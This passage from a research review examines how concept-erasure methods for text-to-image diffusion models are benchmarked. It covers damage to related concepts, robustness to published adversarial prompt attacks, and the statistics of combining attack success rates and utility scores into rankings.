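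*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, a benchmark built around four relationships between concepts. Paired concepts may look alike (cat and tiger), be artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), belong to the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), or often appear together in speech (sun and moon). The benchmark covers more than 100 concepts, each with over ten prompts and ten images per prompt. CLIP classifies each image as showing the requested concept or not. The table gives the percentage classified as showing it for two of the relationships.

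| Model | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |

The two adversarially trained methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, erased their targets most thoroughly but also did the most damage to the styles of similar artists. UCE damaged similar concepts least, probably because its edit is narrow. But because the edit is narrow, UCE still drew the erased object in 68% of images when the prompt used a synonym such as "kitten" for "cat".

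A model can draw the right neighbour after erasure but with more visible flaws. Amara and colleagues scored images with a model trained on people's ratings of such flaws, where higher scores mean fewer flaws. For neighbours of "cat", the score fell from 88 for the original model to 72 for UCE, 74 for MACE and 75 for AdvUnlearn. UCE drew similar animals nearly as often as before, but with about as many distortions as the other methods. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's, both for overall quality and for having fewer distortions. The group was small and came from one institution, but its judgements agree with the automatic score.

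In the Side Effect Evaluation, Saha and colleagues also tested concepts the models should have kept, using prompts that combine everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on these prompts fell from 92% for the original model to 67% for UCE and between 53% and 58% for the other five methods. It was lowest for prompts close to the erased concept. For example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

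These losses are surprisingly large, given that UCE's ImageReward and FID on COCO captions barely changed in Moon and colleagues' tests, which also used everyday objects. The difference may come from the edits, the prompts or the scoring. The detectors probably didn't cause it, because CLIP and three VQA models gave nearly the same accuracies.

### Separating styles from objects

The benchmarks above define a target's neighbours only loosely. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues use a more controlled dataset, which shows 20 kinds of object in 60 painting styles, so each image has one of 1,200 known combinations of style and object. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion on these images and train one classifier for styles and another for objects.

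Three accuracies measure the result of erasing a style. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images requested in the target style that the classifier does not recognise as that style. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correct results for the other 59 styles, and cross-domain retain accuracy is the same share for the objects. When the target is an object, in-domain retain accuracy covers the other objects and cross-domain retain accuracy covers the styles.

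Reporting in-domain and cross-domain accuracy separately helps distinguish damage to related concepts from general damage. A model that has lost Van Gogh along with every other painter will do badly in-domain but can do well cross-domain, while a model with general damage will do badly on both. Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods and found that none was best on all their measures. But their results apply to a model fine-tuned on their images, and a style learned from a small, tidy dataset may be easier to separate than one learned from the web.

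### Testing every concept against every other

HUB and EraseBench choose neighbours in advance, assuming that erasure damages concepts similar to the target. Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring the damage to every concept in a set. They used sets of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes, and erased each concept separately with three methods. The methods were UCE, a distillation method called SPARE, and MUNBa, which treats forgetting and preserving as two sides in a bargaining game. They then had each of the 900 resulting models draw all 100 concepts in its set with four seeds, producing 360,000 images.

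No measure of similarity reliably predicted which concepts would be damaged, whether it compared names, images, internal activations or listed attributes. In one of the clearer cases, SPARE on scenes, the correlation between similarity and damage was only −0.28, which explains about 8% of the variation. Looking only at the closest neighbour predicted damage better in that case. The scene most similar to the target was among the five most damaged for 56 of the 100 scenes, compared with about five expected by chance. With MUNBa, which did by far the most damage overall, the same test did only slightly better than chance.

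Testing concepts similar to the erased one is a reasonable way to start looking for damage, but it will miss some. Testing a random sample of other concepts from the same category would catch more.

The retain set, the concepts a method tries to preserve during training, can matter more than the choice of method. Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased "football field" with SPARE three times, changing only the retain set. The CLIP score for indoor basketball courts fell by 12.4 points with the default set, 0.1 with only sports scenes, and 15.5 with no sports scenes. The score for the football field itself fell by 9.9 points with the default set and 15.2 with the sports-only set, so protecting related scenes didn't weaken the erasure.

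Amara and colleagues saw the opposite when they erased "cat". As they added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the retain set, these neighbours looked better, but cats gradually returned. Both results come from very small experiments, and Amara and colleagues illustrate theirs with example images only. Together, the results suggest the outcome depends on the method and the concept. To make comparisons fair, every paper should list its retain set and test neighbours that are not in it. Otherwise a method can score well simply because its designers put the right words in the retain set.

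### When the target is only part of the prompt

Many prompts mention the target alongside other things. If a prompt asks for Mickey Mouse riding a bicycle past a lighthouse, a model with Mickey Mouse erased should still draw the bicycle and the lighthouse. Moon and colleagues call this "selective alignment" and measure it with questions, much as TIFA does. A language model lists the physical things in a prompt other than the target, and a vision-language model checks whether each one is in the image. The researchers used 1,000 prompts per concept and left out NSFW content because it tends to affect the whole scene.

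The scores range only from 0.50 for Receler to 0.60 for AC. The original model scores 0.56, below AC, UCE, SLD and MACE. Moon and colleagues suggest that the original model has a harder task because it must also fit the target into the picture. If so, its score isn't a fair upper limit. A better reference would be the original model's score on the same prompt with a neutral word, such as "mouse", in place of the target's name.

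Counting objects also misses changes in their attributes. Saha and colleagues used prompts that give the target an attribute and then name a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. The original model gave the second object the target's attribute in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to 52% for UCE and to between 57% and 61% for the other five methods. When the bench disappeared, the image often showed a wooden bird, which would pass a check for whether a bird is present.

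Saha and colleagues describe this as attribute leakage caused by erasure. But erasing "bench" leaves "wooden" with nothing to describe, and even an undamaged model might then apply it to the bird. To find out how much damage the edit itself did, researchers could give the original model the same prompt with "bench" deleted.

### Testing robustness and utility on the same model

Robustness and utility scores describe a trade-off only if they come from the same erased model with the same settings. Otherwise a table can combine the robustness of a strong edit with the utility of a weak one.

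This mistake is easy to make with Chen and colleagues' tables, because their COCO results come from models with all three themes erased, while their Ring-A-Bell results come from models with only one erased. Pairing MACE's robustness to Ring-A-Bell with its FID of 51 makes it look worse than it is. The same pairing makes ESD-u look better than it is, because its FID of 17.8 comes from a model that barely erased anything.

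The sampler, number of steps and guidance scale should also stay the same. For inference-time methods, so should the strength of the intervention, since weakening it for harmless prompts and strengthening it for attacks would amount to testing two systems. If a deployed system adjusts itself to each prompt, both tests should include the part that makes the adjustment.

Matching the strength of the erasure is harder. Before comparing the damage, Benitez Pereira and colleagues tuned their three methods by hand so that all three would be equally good at erasing people and scenes. The methods still differed considerably in how much they erased, though less than on dog breeds, where the researchers hadn't tried to match them.

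### Does robustness cost utility?

*TEA* and Lu and colleagues both found that methods with strong resistance to attacks tend to do more damage. Moon and colleagues' averages for seven methods fit this pattern. The rank correlation between robustness to Ring-A-Bell and preservation of neighbours is about −0.6. The correlation between robustness and FID is weaker, at about −0.4, so the damage is clearer near the target than on COCO captions. With only seven methods, either correlation could be due to chance.

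If two methods differ in more than robustness, comparing them can't show how much damage the added robustness causes. UCE and RECE are better suited to this comparison because RECE is much like UCE with an adversarial step added. For each method, the table gives the percentage of images that showed the requested concept in tests by Saha and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, both for the target concept and for concepts that should survive erasure.

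| Target erased | UCE, target | RECE, target | UCE, other concepts | RECE, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Saha) | 30.0 | 23.1 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Alpine sea holly (Shi) | 0 | 0 | 61.6 | 64.9 |
| Camellia (Shi) | 32 | 0 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever (Shi) | 4 | 0 | 49.1 | 61.5 |
| Bluetick hound (Shi) | 0 | 0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |

In Saha and colleagues' test, RECE's stronger erasure lowered accuracy on other concepts by nine points. In all four of Shi and colleagues' cases, however, RECE erased the target at least as well as UCE and preserved neighbouring concepts better. Different retain sets could explain the reversal. The damage from adding an adversarial step seems to depend on how researchers apply it.

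The evidence of damage is stronger when researchers push an edit further, as they do with SLD's settings and in a preliminary experiment in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). The experiment started with Diff-QuickFix, a closed-form edit to the first layer of the text encoder, which reduced unsafe images on a subset of I2P from 24.8% to 7.1% and the CLIP score on COCO from 31.0 to 27.3. A more aggressive variant, which pushes the layer's output towards random directions, reduced unsafe images to 0.75% and the CLIP score to 18.7. I2P isn't an attack, though, so this is evidence about the damage from stronger erasure, which may differ from the damage from making erasure robust to attacks.

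Two recent methods are reported to avoid most of the damage. The first, by Shi and colleagues, needs no training. It suppresses the target concept's directions in the text vectors and strengthens those of neighbouring concepts. It preserved 76% to 84% of neighbours in the four cases above, the best result of the ten methods in each. Its lead over the next best method that erased the target completely was only 0.5 points for sea holly (over SLD) and 2.6 points for the bluetick. The lead was much larger in the other two cases, but the target still appeared in 12% and 16% of images. These tests didn't include an attack, so they show that a method can spare neighbours better, but not that it can also be robust.

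Lee and colleagues also claim that their method, HiRM, is robust. It changes only the first block of the text encoder, but the change is optimised for its effect on the encoder's final output, which represents the meaning of the whole prompt. They report strong results on UnlearnCanvas and against Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, with little loss of quality. All three attacks search for text, which has to pass through the encoder that HiRM changed. One version of HiRM also erases nudity by subtracting a direction computed the same way as Ring-A-Bell's, so Ring-A-Bell isn't an independent test of that version. An attack that optimises word vectors, such as CCE, would be a harder test, since CCE often succeeded against AdvUnlearn, which also protects only the text encoder.

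## Combining results from several attacks into a ranking

Testing erased models against several attacks produces a table of success rates, and researchers need a rule to turn that table into a ranking. The choice of rule matters most for methods that resist some attacks much better than others.

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. Its method, also called BARRIER, trains the model to treat a request for a nude person like a request for a clothed one. A penalty limits how much the trained layers' responses can change for inputs outside the target concept's region. The penalty gives a mathematical bound on damage to those layers but, as Miksa and colleagues point out, no guarantee about erasure. They tested the method on nudity with the three attacks of the STEREO protocol. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

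| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 94.7% |
| STEREO | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| BARRIER | 37.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 22.8% | 37.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 23.2% | 66.3% |
| RECE | 53.1% | 9.5% | 46.3% | 36.3% | 53.1% |
| MACE | 41.9% | 5.3% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 66.3% |
| ESD | 43.2% | 35.8% | 86.3% | 55.1% | 86.3% |
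| UCE | 70.5% | 35.8% | 70.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% |

BARRIER and AdvUnlearn have almost the same mean, but AdvUnlearn's maximum is 28 points higher. RECE ranks below AdvUnlearn by mean but above it by maximum, and ESD and UCE also change places. The only clear result under both rules is that STEREO ranks first.

Miksa and colleagues probably copied some of these rows from earlier papers. Nearly all the attack rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 95 cases, but the UnlearnDiffAtk rates for the original model, AdvUnlearn, MACE and RECE do not. ESD and UCE also share an FID of 14.49 and a CLIP score of 31.32 in this table but have different values in another table in the same paper. So the attacks may not have been run under the same conditions. Still, AdvUnlearn's uneven results are probably real, because *To Erase, or Not to Erase* found a similar pattern under the same protocol,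 with rates of 5%, 3% and 68%.

### Mean, maximum and worst case

Suppose that researchers run $A$ attacks on the same $n$ test cases. Let $x_{ia}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $i$ and 0 if it fails, so that the attack's success rate is $r_a=\frac1n\sum_i x_{ia}$. Three summaries of the results are

$$\text{mean}=\frac1A\sum_a r_a,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_a r_a,\qquad \text{per-case worst case}=\frac1n\sum_i\max_a x_{ia}.$$

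The mean describes an attacker who picks an attack at random. The maximum describes one who knows which attack works best overall and uses it every time. The per-case worst case describes one who tries every attack on every case and needs only one to work.

The per-case worst case, meaning the share of cases that at least one attack breaks, can't be calculated from the attacks' success rates alone. It lies between the highest rate and the sum of the rates. If three attacks each succeed in 30% of cases, together they break 30% if they all succeed on the same cases, about 66% if their successes are independent, and 90% if they never overlap.

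BARRIER's robustness is therefore less certain than its maximum in the table above suggests. If all three attacks used the same cases, the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeds would be between 66% and 70% for AdvUnlearn, but between 38% and 68% for BARRIER. Against an attacker who tries all three, BARRIER could be much safer than AdvUnlearn or about equally weak. Miksa and colleagues could settle this without running more attacks by publishing the result for each case.

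The mean also depends on which attacks are in the suite. Adding two prompt attacks that did about as well as the existing two would lower AdvUnlearn's mean to about 15% and raise BARRIER's to about 25%. Adding another attack like CCE would instead give AdvUnlearn a mean of 34% and BARRIER one of 21%. Near-duplicate attacks like these could reverse the order of the two methods or widen the gap between them without adding new information about the models, but they barely change the maximum.

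The maximum is biased upward in small samples because it tends to select an attack that succeeded unusually often by chance. If five attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and researchers test each on ten cases, the highest observed rate will average about 35%. With 480 cases per attack, it will average about 22%. Adding attacks can also raise the maximum and the per-case worst case but never lower them, so a score from a suite of three attacks is not comparable with one from a suite of ten.

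### Attacks that a method trained on

AdvUnlearn trains against changes to the prompt, and STEREO trains against optimised word vectors. Miksa and colleagues say they expected low attack success rates for both methods, since both were optimised directly against these attacks. This is fair for STEREO, but CCE's 66% success rate against AdvUnlearn shows that AdvUnlearn's training helped little against an attack that searches a different space.

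Training against a known attack is a legitimate defence, and a low rate under that attack is useful to know, but it doesn't predict how the method will do against a new one. To estimate that, a comparison needs a held-out attack, one that the developers used neither to train the method nor to choose its settings.

Ideally, the held-out attack should search a space that none of the methods trained on. Miksa and colleagues' three attacks cover only prompts and word vectors, so none qualifies for comparing AdvUnlearn with STEREO. Li and colleagues also used attacks on images and starting noise, and STEREO's maximum in their results is 60%, compared with 4% in the table above. Part of that gap could come from the choice of concepts, because Li and colleagues averaged over six, while Miksa and colleagues tested only nudity.

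It isn't always clear which methods count as adversarially trained. Miksa and colleagues claim that BARRIER has the lowest rates under UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE among methods without adversarial training. They include RECE in that group, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as an example of adversarial training. The claim holds either way, since RECE has higher rates than BARRIER under both attacks. Listing the attacks that each method's developers used in training and tuning would be clearer.

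Held-out attacks also go out of date, because once researchers publish an attack, developers can tune their methods against it, perhaps without meaning to. Benchmark organizers could keep one attack private and run it on submitted models, but the results would be harder for outsiders to check.

### Nine methods under five attacks

Li and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with nine erasure methods, five attacks, six concepts and 80 prompts per concept. The nine methods include their own, CeFlune, which retrains only the layers that respond differently to the target's name than to an empty prompt. ConceptPrune removes individual weights associated with the concept, and AEGIS is another method designed to resist attacks. Each rate below is an average over the six concepts.

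| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL | IVO | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 0.0% | 3.3% | 26.6% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 45.0% |
| STEREO | 2.9% | 2.9% | 24.8% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 28.1% | 59.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.7% | 3.3% | 25.7% | 62.1% | 57.5% | 30.1% | 62.1% |
| RECE | 4.8% | 11.5% | 55.9% | 66.5% | 61.3% | 40.0% | 66.5% |
| SalUn | 11.3% | 4.6% | 55.6% | 71.0% | 65.0% | 41.5% | 71.0% |
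| ConceptPrune | 18.1% | 6.5% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 45.7% | 73.5% |
| ESD | 18.5% | 6.9% | 58.1% | 85.6% | 94.2% | 52.7% | 94.2% |
| AEGIS | 19.4% | 9.8% | 72.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 59.1% | 97.3% |
| UCE | 23.3% | 17.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 86.5% | 61.4% | 90.8% |

Li and colleagues define resistance to attack as the maximum over attacks, but their main claim is about the mean. Choosing between the maximum and the mean affects the ranking less here than in Miksa and colleagues' table. The six best methods are in the same order either way, and only UCE, ESD and AEGIS change rank. CeFlune leads STEREO by 4.4 points on the mean and 14.6 on the maximum.

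Much of that lead depends on IVO, Li and colleagues' own attack. Without IVO, CeFlune has a mean of 18.7% and a maximum of 45%, while STEREO has a mean of 20.2% and a maximum of 50%. With only the three prompt attacks, the means for CeFlune, STEREO and AdvUnlearn are all between 10.0% and 10.2%. CeFlune's advantage therefore comes from resisting attacks on images and starting noise.

When researchers introduce an attack and a defence together, they may have tuned one against the other. Li and colleagues report IVO's success rate against CeFlune for thirteen combinations of loss weights, so IVO may not be a held-out attack for CeFlune. But they didn't choose the weights that perform best under IVO. Raising one weight to four times its default lowers the success rate from 43.5% to 39.4% and slightly improves erasure and utility. IVO also succeeds less often against all thirteen combinations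 than against STEREO, so CeFlune's lead over STEREO under IVO doesn't depend on which combination they chose.

Adding later fine-tuning as a sixth attack would change the order. Li and colleagues trained small add-on matrices on 2,000 Van Gogh pictures generated by the original model. After 100 steps, a classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in every test image from CeFlune but only 27.5% of those from AdvUnlearn. With these rates as a sixth column, CeFlune's mean would be 36% and AdvUnlearn's 30%. The fine-tuning result is better kept in a separate column because it covers only one concept, and AdvUnlearn may have done well because the training left its text encoder alone.

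### What small samples can show

The *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* goes further than averaging results across attacks by combining robustness and utility into a single score. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) describe the software behind it in *eval-unlearn*, which includes twelve erasure methods and nine metrics. They say all the methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 except SLD, which uses a variant fine-tuned for safety. The paper contains no results and does not define the combined score, so the leaderboard is the only source for both.

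Eval-Learn doesn't state how many cases it used for the leaderboard, but the scores increase in steps that suggest about 50 for I2P, 10 for Ring-A-Bell and 12 for MMA-Diffusion. The software's defaults are higher. The default limit for I2P is 500 prompts, according to eval-learn's documentation page *ASR I2P*, and the limit for Ring-A-Bell is the same. MMA-Diffusion defaults to 15 cases and a fairly weak search, which uses about one thirty-third of the computation required by the attack's original settings, according to eval-learn's *MMA-Diffusion*.

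Several methods score zero on these tests, which establishes less than it seems to. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, it fails on all $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.025^{1/n}.$$

| Result | Highest true rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
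| 0 of 10 | 31% |
| 0 of 12 | 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 7% |
| 0 of 500 | 0.7% |

Eight of the twelve methods have a Ring-A-Bell score of zero, and the worst score, AC's, is 0.20. But the difference between zero and two successes in ten cases could easily be due to chance (a two-sided exact test gives a p-value of 0.47), so this column can't separate even the best methods from the worst. The other two columns can separate the best from the worst, but not methods with similar scores.

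The utility scores have similar problems. FID ranges from 126 to 242, far above the 13 that Moon and colleagues measured for the original model, probably largely because FID rises when researchers use few images. The leaderboard has no row for the original model, so readers can't tell how much of AdvUnlearn's 126 is damage from erasure. Adding one should be easy, because Mansi and colleagues say the software can evaluate any model hosted on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The leaderboard also has no column for P4D, although the software includes that attack.

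When methods are ranked on small samples, the top method is also more likely than the others to have been tested on a favourable sample. Li and colleagues' choice of prompts shows how selecting the best results can favour lucky ones. They kept only prompts for which the original model had produced the concept in all five trial images, but in the test itself the model produced it in 86% of images on average, and in only 68% for tench.

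### How the composite changes the order

The leaderboard ranks methods by BenchScore, which combines a safety score $S$ and a quality score $Q$:

$$B(\alpha)=\alpha S+(1-\alpha)Q.$$

It gives one version with $\alpha=0.6$ and another with $\alpha=0.4$, then sorts by their average. SSD, which shrinks the weights most important to the target concept, comes first at $\alpha=0.6$, and MACE comes first at $\alpha=0.4$.

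The leaderboard doesn't define $S$ or $Q$, but both can be recovered from the two published versions:

$$S=3B(0.6)-2B(0.4),\qquad Q=3B(0.4)-2B(0.6).$$

These values determine the best method for any weight. SAFREE comes first when $\alpha$ is below about 0.29, MACE between 0.29 and 0.48, SSD between 0.48 and 0.94, and TraSCE above that. TraSCE is an inference-time method that badly damages images (its FID is 231), so with a high enough weight on safety, a method can rank first despite the kind of failure that a utility score is supposed to penalize.

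Judging from the recovered values, the leaderboard probably rescales each metric so that the worst of the twelve methods gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages the rescaled metrics. In this reconstruction, $S$ is the average of the three attack success rates and unlearning accuracy (UA), and $Q$ is the average of FID, CLIP score, TIFA and IRA, the share of images of retained concepts that a classifier recognises correctly. The results match all twelve rows to within rounding.

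However, this reconstruction only works if a higher UA lowers the safety score. eval-learn's *Concepts* defines UA as the share of target-concept images that are not classified as the target, so a higher UA should be better. The problem is clearest for Concept Steerers, which scores zero under all three attacks and, by this reconstruction, has the highest UA in the table at 0.7. Yet its $S$ is only 0.75, which is what it would get with full marks on the three attacks and none on UA.

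Either BenchScore counts UA the wrong way round, or the stored values mean the opposite of what the documentation says. The first seems more likely, because the three methods with the worst attack results (AC, CoGFD and SAFREE) have a UA of only 0 or 0.1. Reversing UA would put SLD first with 0.825, just ahead of MACE with 0.822, and move SSD from first to third.

Rescaling by the best and worst methods causes further problems even if every metric is scored in the right direction. The highest Ring-A-Bell rate in the table is 0.20, so the formula stretches a difference of two images out of ten across the whole range from 0 to 1. If the detector had flagged one more of SSD's ten Ring-A-Bell images, SSD's average BenchScore would have fallen from 0.808 to 0.745, moving it from first place to fifth.

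Each method's score also depends on which other methods are in the table. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers have the three worst FIDs. Removing them and rescaling the rest with the same formula puts MACE and UCE first and second, while SSD drops to third and SLD drops from third to sixth. Rescaling each metric against fixed reference points, such as the original model's score and a chosen limit for acceptable damage, would keep a method's score from depending on the others.

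Some composites use a harmonic mean instead. *Concepts* describes another metric in the software, ERR, as the harmonic mean of forgetting, retention and robustness to attacks. For forgetting $F$, retention $R$ and robustness $A_r$, this is

$$\mathrm{ERR}=\frac{3}{1/F+1/R+1/A_r}.$$

A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets an ERR of 0.25, compared with an ordinary average of 0.63, so one failure lowers the score sharply even when the other results are strong. But a method that scores about 0.25 on all three would get the same ERR, even though the two models would suit very different uses. *Genμ* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an Erasing-Retention-Robustness score with five components, including the preservation of similar concepts, so readers need to check which version a paper uses.

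### Plotting utility against the strongest attack

Plotting each method's utility against its highest attack success rate avoids having to choose weights. One method clearly beats another if it is better on both axes. If each is better on one, the choice depends on how much utility the user is willing to lose. The table below gives the points for this graph from Li and colleagues' results. The CLIP score on 200 COCO captions measures utility, and the original model scores 25.75.

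| Method | Highest attack success rate | CLIP score | Better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CeFlune | 45.0% | 24.57 | None |
| STEREO | 59.6% | 24.74 | None |
| AdvUnlearn | 62.1% | 25.25 | None |
| RECE | 66.5% | 24.34 | CeFlune, STEREO, AdvUnlearn |
| SalUn | 71.0% | 25.50 | None |
| ConceptPrune | 73.5% | 25.56 | None |
| UCE | 90.8% | 25.65 | None |
| ESD | 94.2% | 24.99 | AdvUnlearn, SalUn, ConceptPrune, UCE |
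| AEGIS | 97.3% | 24.40 | All except RECE |

Only three of the nine methods are clearly worse than another method. Among the other six, the more robust methods lose more of their CLIP score. A composite score would still rank all six, but their order would mostly depend on how the score is weighted.

The choice of utility metric also affects the graph. In Miksa and colleagues' results, MACE has the best FID of the erased models, so no other method beats it on both FID and the maximum. If we use CLIP score instead of FID, STEREO beats MACE on both CLIP score and the maximum. STEREO also beats BARRIER on FID and the maximum, but BARRIER has a slightly higher CLIP score. Drawing one graph for each utility metric would show both results. Moon and colleagues' benchmark also keeps its measures separate, which makes it easier to see where each method fails.

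These graphs also need error bars. If BARRIER and AdvUnlearn were both tested on 95 cases, the exact 95% interval for the maximum in Miksa and colleagues' results is about 28% to 48% for BARRIER and 56% to 76% for AdvUnlearn. That gap is too large for the sample of prompts to explain. Many of the CLIP score gaps between methods in Li and colleagues' results are much smaller, and 200 captions may not be enough to distinguish the methods.

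### Paired tests and repeated erasure runs

Two methods can be compared more precisely if researchers attack both on the same cases. Cases that break both models or neither say nothing about which is more robust. Let $b$ be the number of cases that break only the first model and $c$ the number that break only the second. If the methods are equally robust, each such case is equally likely to fall on either side, so for reasonably large counts

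$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should usually lie between −2 and 2. For small counts, an exact binomial test works better.

Li and colleagues could run a paired test because they used the same 80 prompts per concept throughout. RECALL succeeded in 216 of 480 cases against CeFlune and 241 against STEREO. Treated as separate samples, these rates differ by 5 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 11, so chance could explain the difference. A paired test would find the difference significant if RECALL succeeded against only one of the two models in fewer than about 150 cases, but the number of such cases can't be calculated from the published rates. Under IVO, the difference is 16 points and is significant even without pairing.

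A fixed attack set makes it easy to pair results across methods. eval-learn's *Caching Adversarial Prompts and Technique Weights* recommends generating attack prompts once and reusing them for every method. It also warns that prompts generated on the original model measure only resistance to "generic adversarial prompts". Attacks re-optimised for each method can still be paired by starting each search from the same prompt and reference image.

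But all these tests treat the erased model as fixed. Training the same method again with a different random seed produces a different model, which may be more or less robust. A confidence interval based on prompts doesn't include this variation, no matter how many prompts are used. Suppose a model's success rate is about 40% on 95 cases, which gives a standard error of 5 points, and retraining changes the rate with a standard deviation of 8 points. The total standard error is then about 9.4 points, and testing thousands more prompts would only reduce it to about 8. Averaging results from three separately trained models would reduce it further.

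Li and colleagues' utility scores suggest that one training run can substantially change a method's average. CeFlune's CLIP score averages 24.57 across six models, but the model with parachutes erased scores 19.58 and the other five average 25.57. Without the parachute model, CeFlune would beat STEREO and AdvUnlearn on both utility and robustness. RECE has a similar outlier, scoring 17.59 for tench and averaging 25.69 for the other five concepts. It is unclear whether these concepts are unusually hard to erase or these runs went badly.

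Other results also suggest that CeFlune might vary between runs. It chooses which layers to retrain by averaging their responses over 60 random seeds. When Li and colleagues used only 50 of those seeds, the overlap with the original choice was 83% on average and as low as 67%. Layers chosen with two separate sets of 60 seeds might overlap less. Changing the loss weights also moved the success rate under IVO between 39% and 57% with no clear pattern, and some of that variation could be training noise.

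The attack can vary as well as the erasure. Li and colleagues report two success rates for IVO against ESD, 94.17% and 95.42%, apparently with the same settings and prompts. The 1.25-point difference is small enough to ignore in this comparison, but it is larger than some of the gaps between methods under the prompt attacks.

Miksa and colleagues' nudity table gives only one value for each method and attack, but they repeated their runs in a separate experiment on image classifiers. Over three runs, BARRIER's accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep varied by only about 0.02 points. Its score in a test of whether an attacker could tell which images had been in the training data averaged 57.3, with a standard deviation of 14, a result they call inconclusive. Although this experiment used a different kind of model and attack, it shows that stable ordinary scores don't guarantee stable results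 under attack.

UCE and SLD don't need repeated training, because UCE's closed-form edit gives the same model each time from the same inputs and SLD has nothing to train. For other methods, the time needed varies widely. Li and colleagues took 36 minutes to erase parachutes with CeFlune and 53 hours with AdvUnlearn, so three runs of AdvUnlearn would take more than six days for one concept. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the erasure for one or two concepts and use the spread in results to judge how large a difference between methods on the other concepts has to be before it is unlikely to come from training variation alone.
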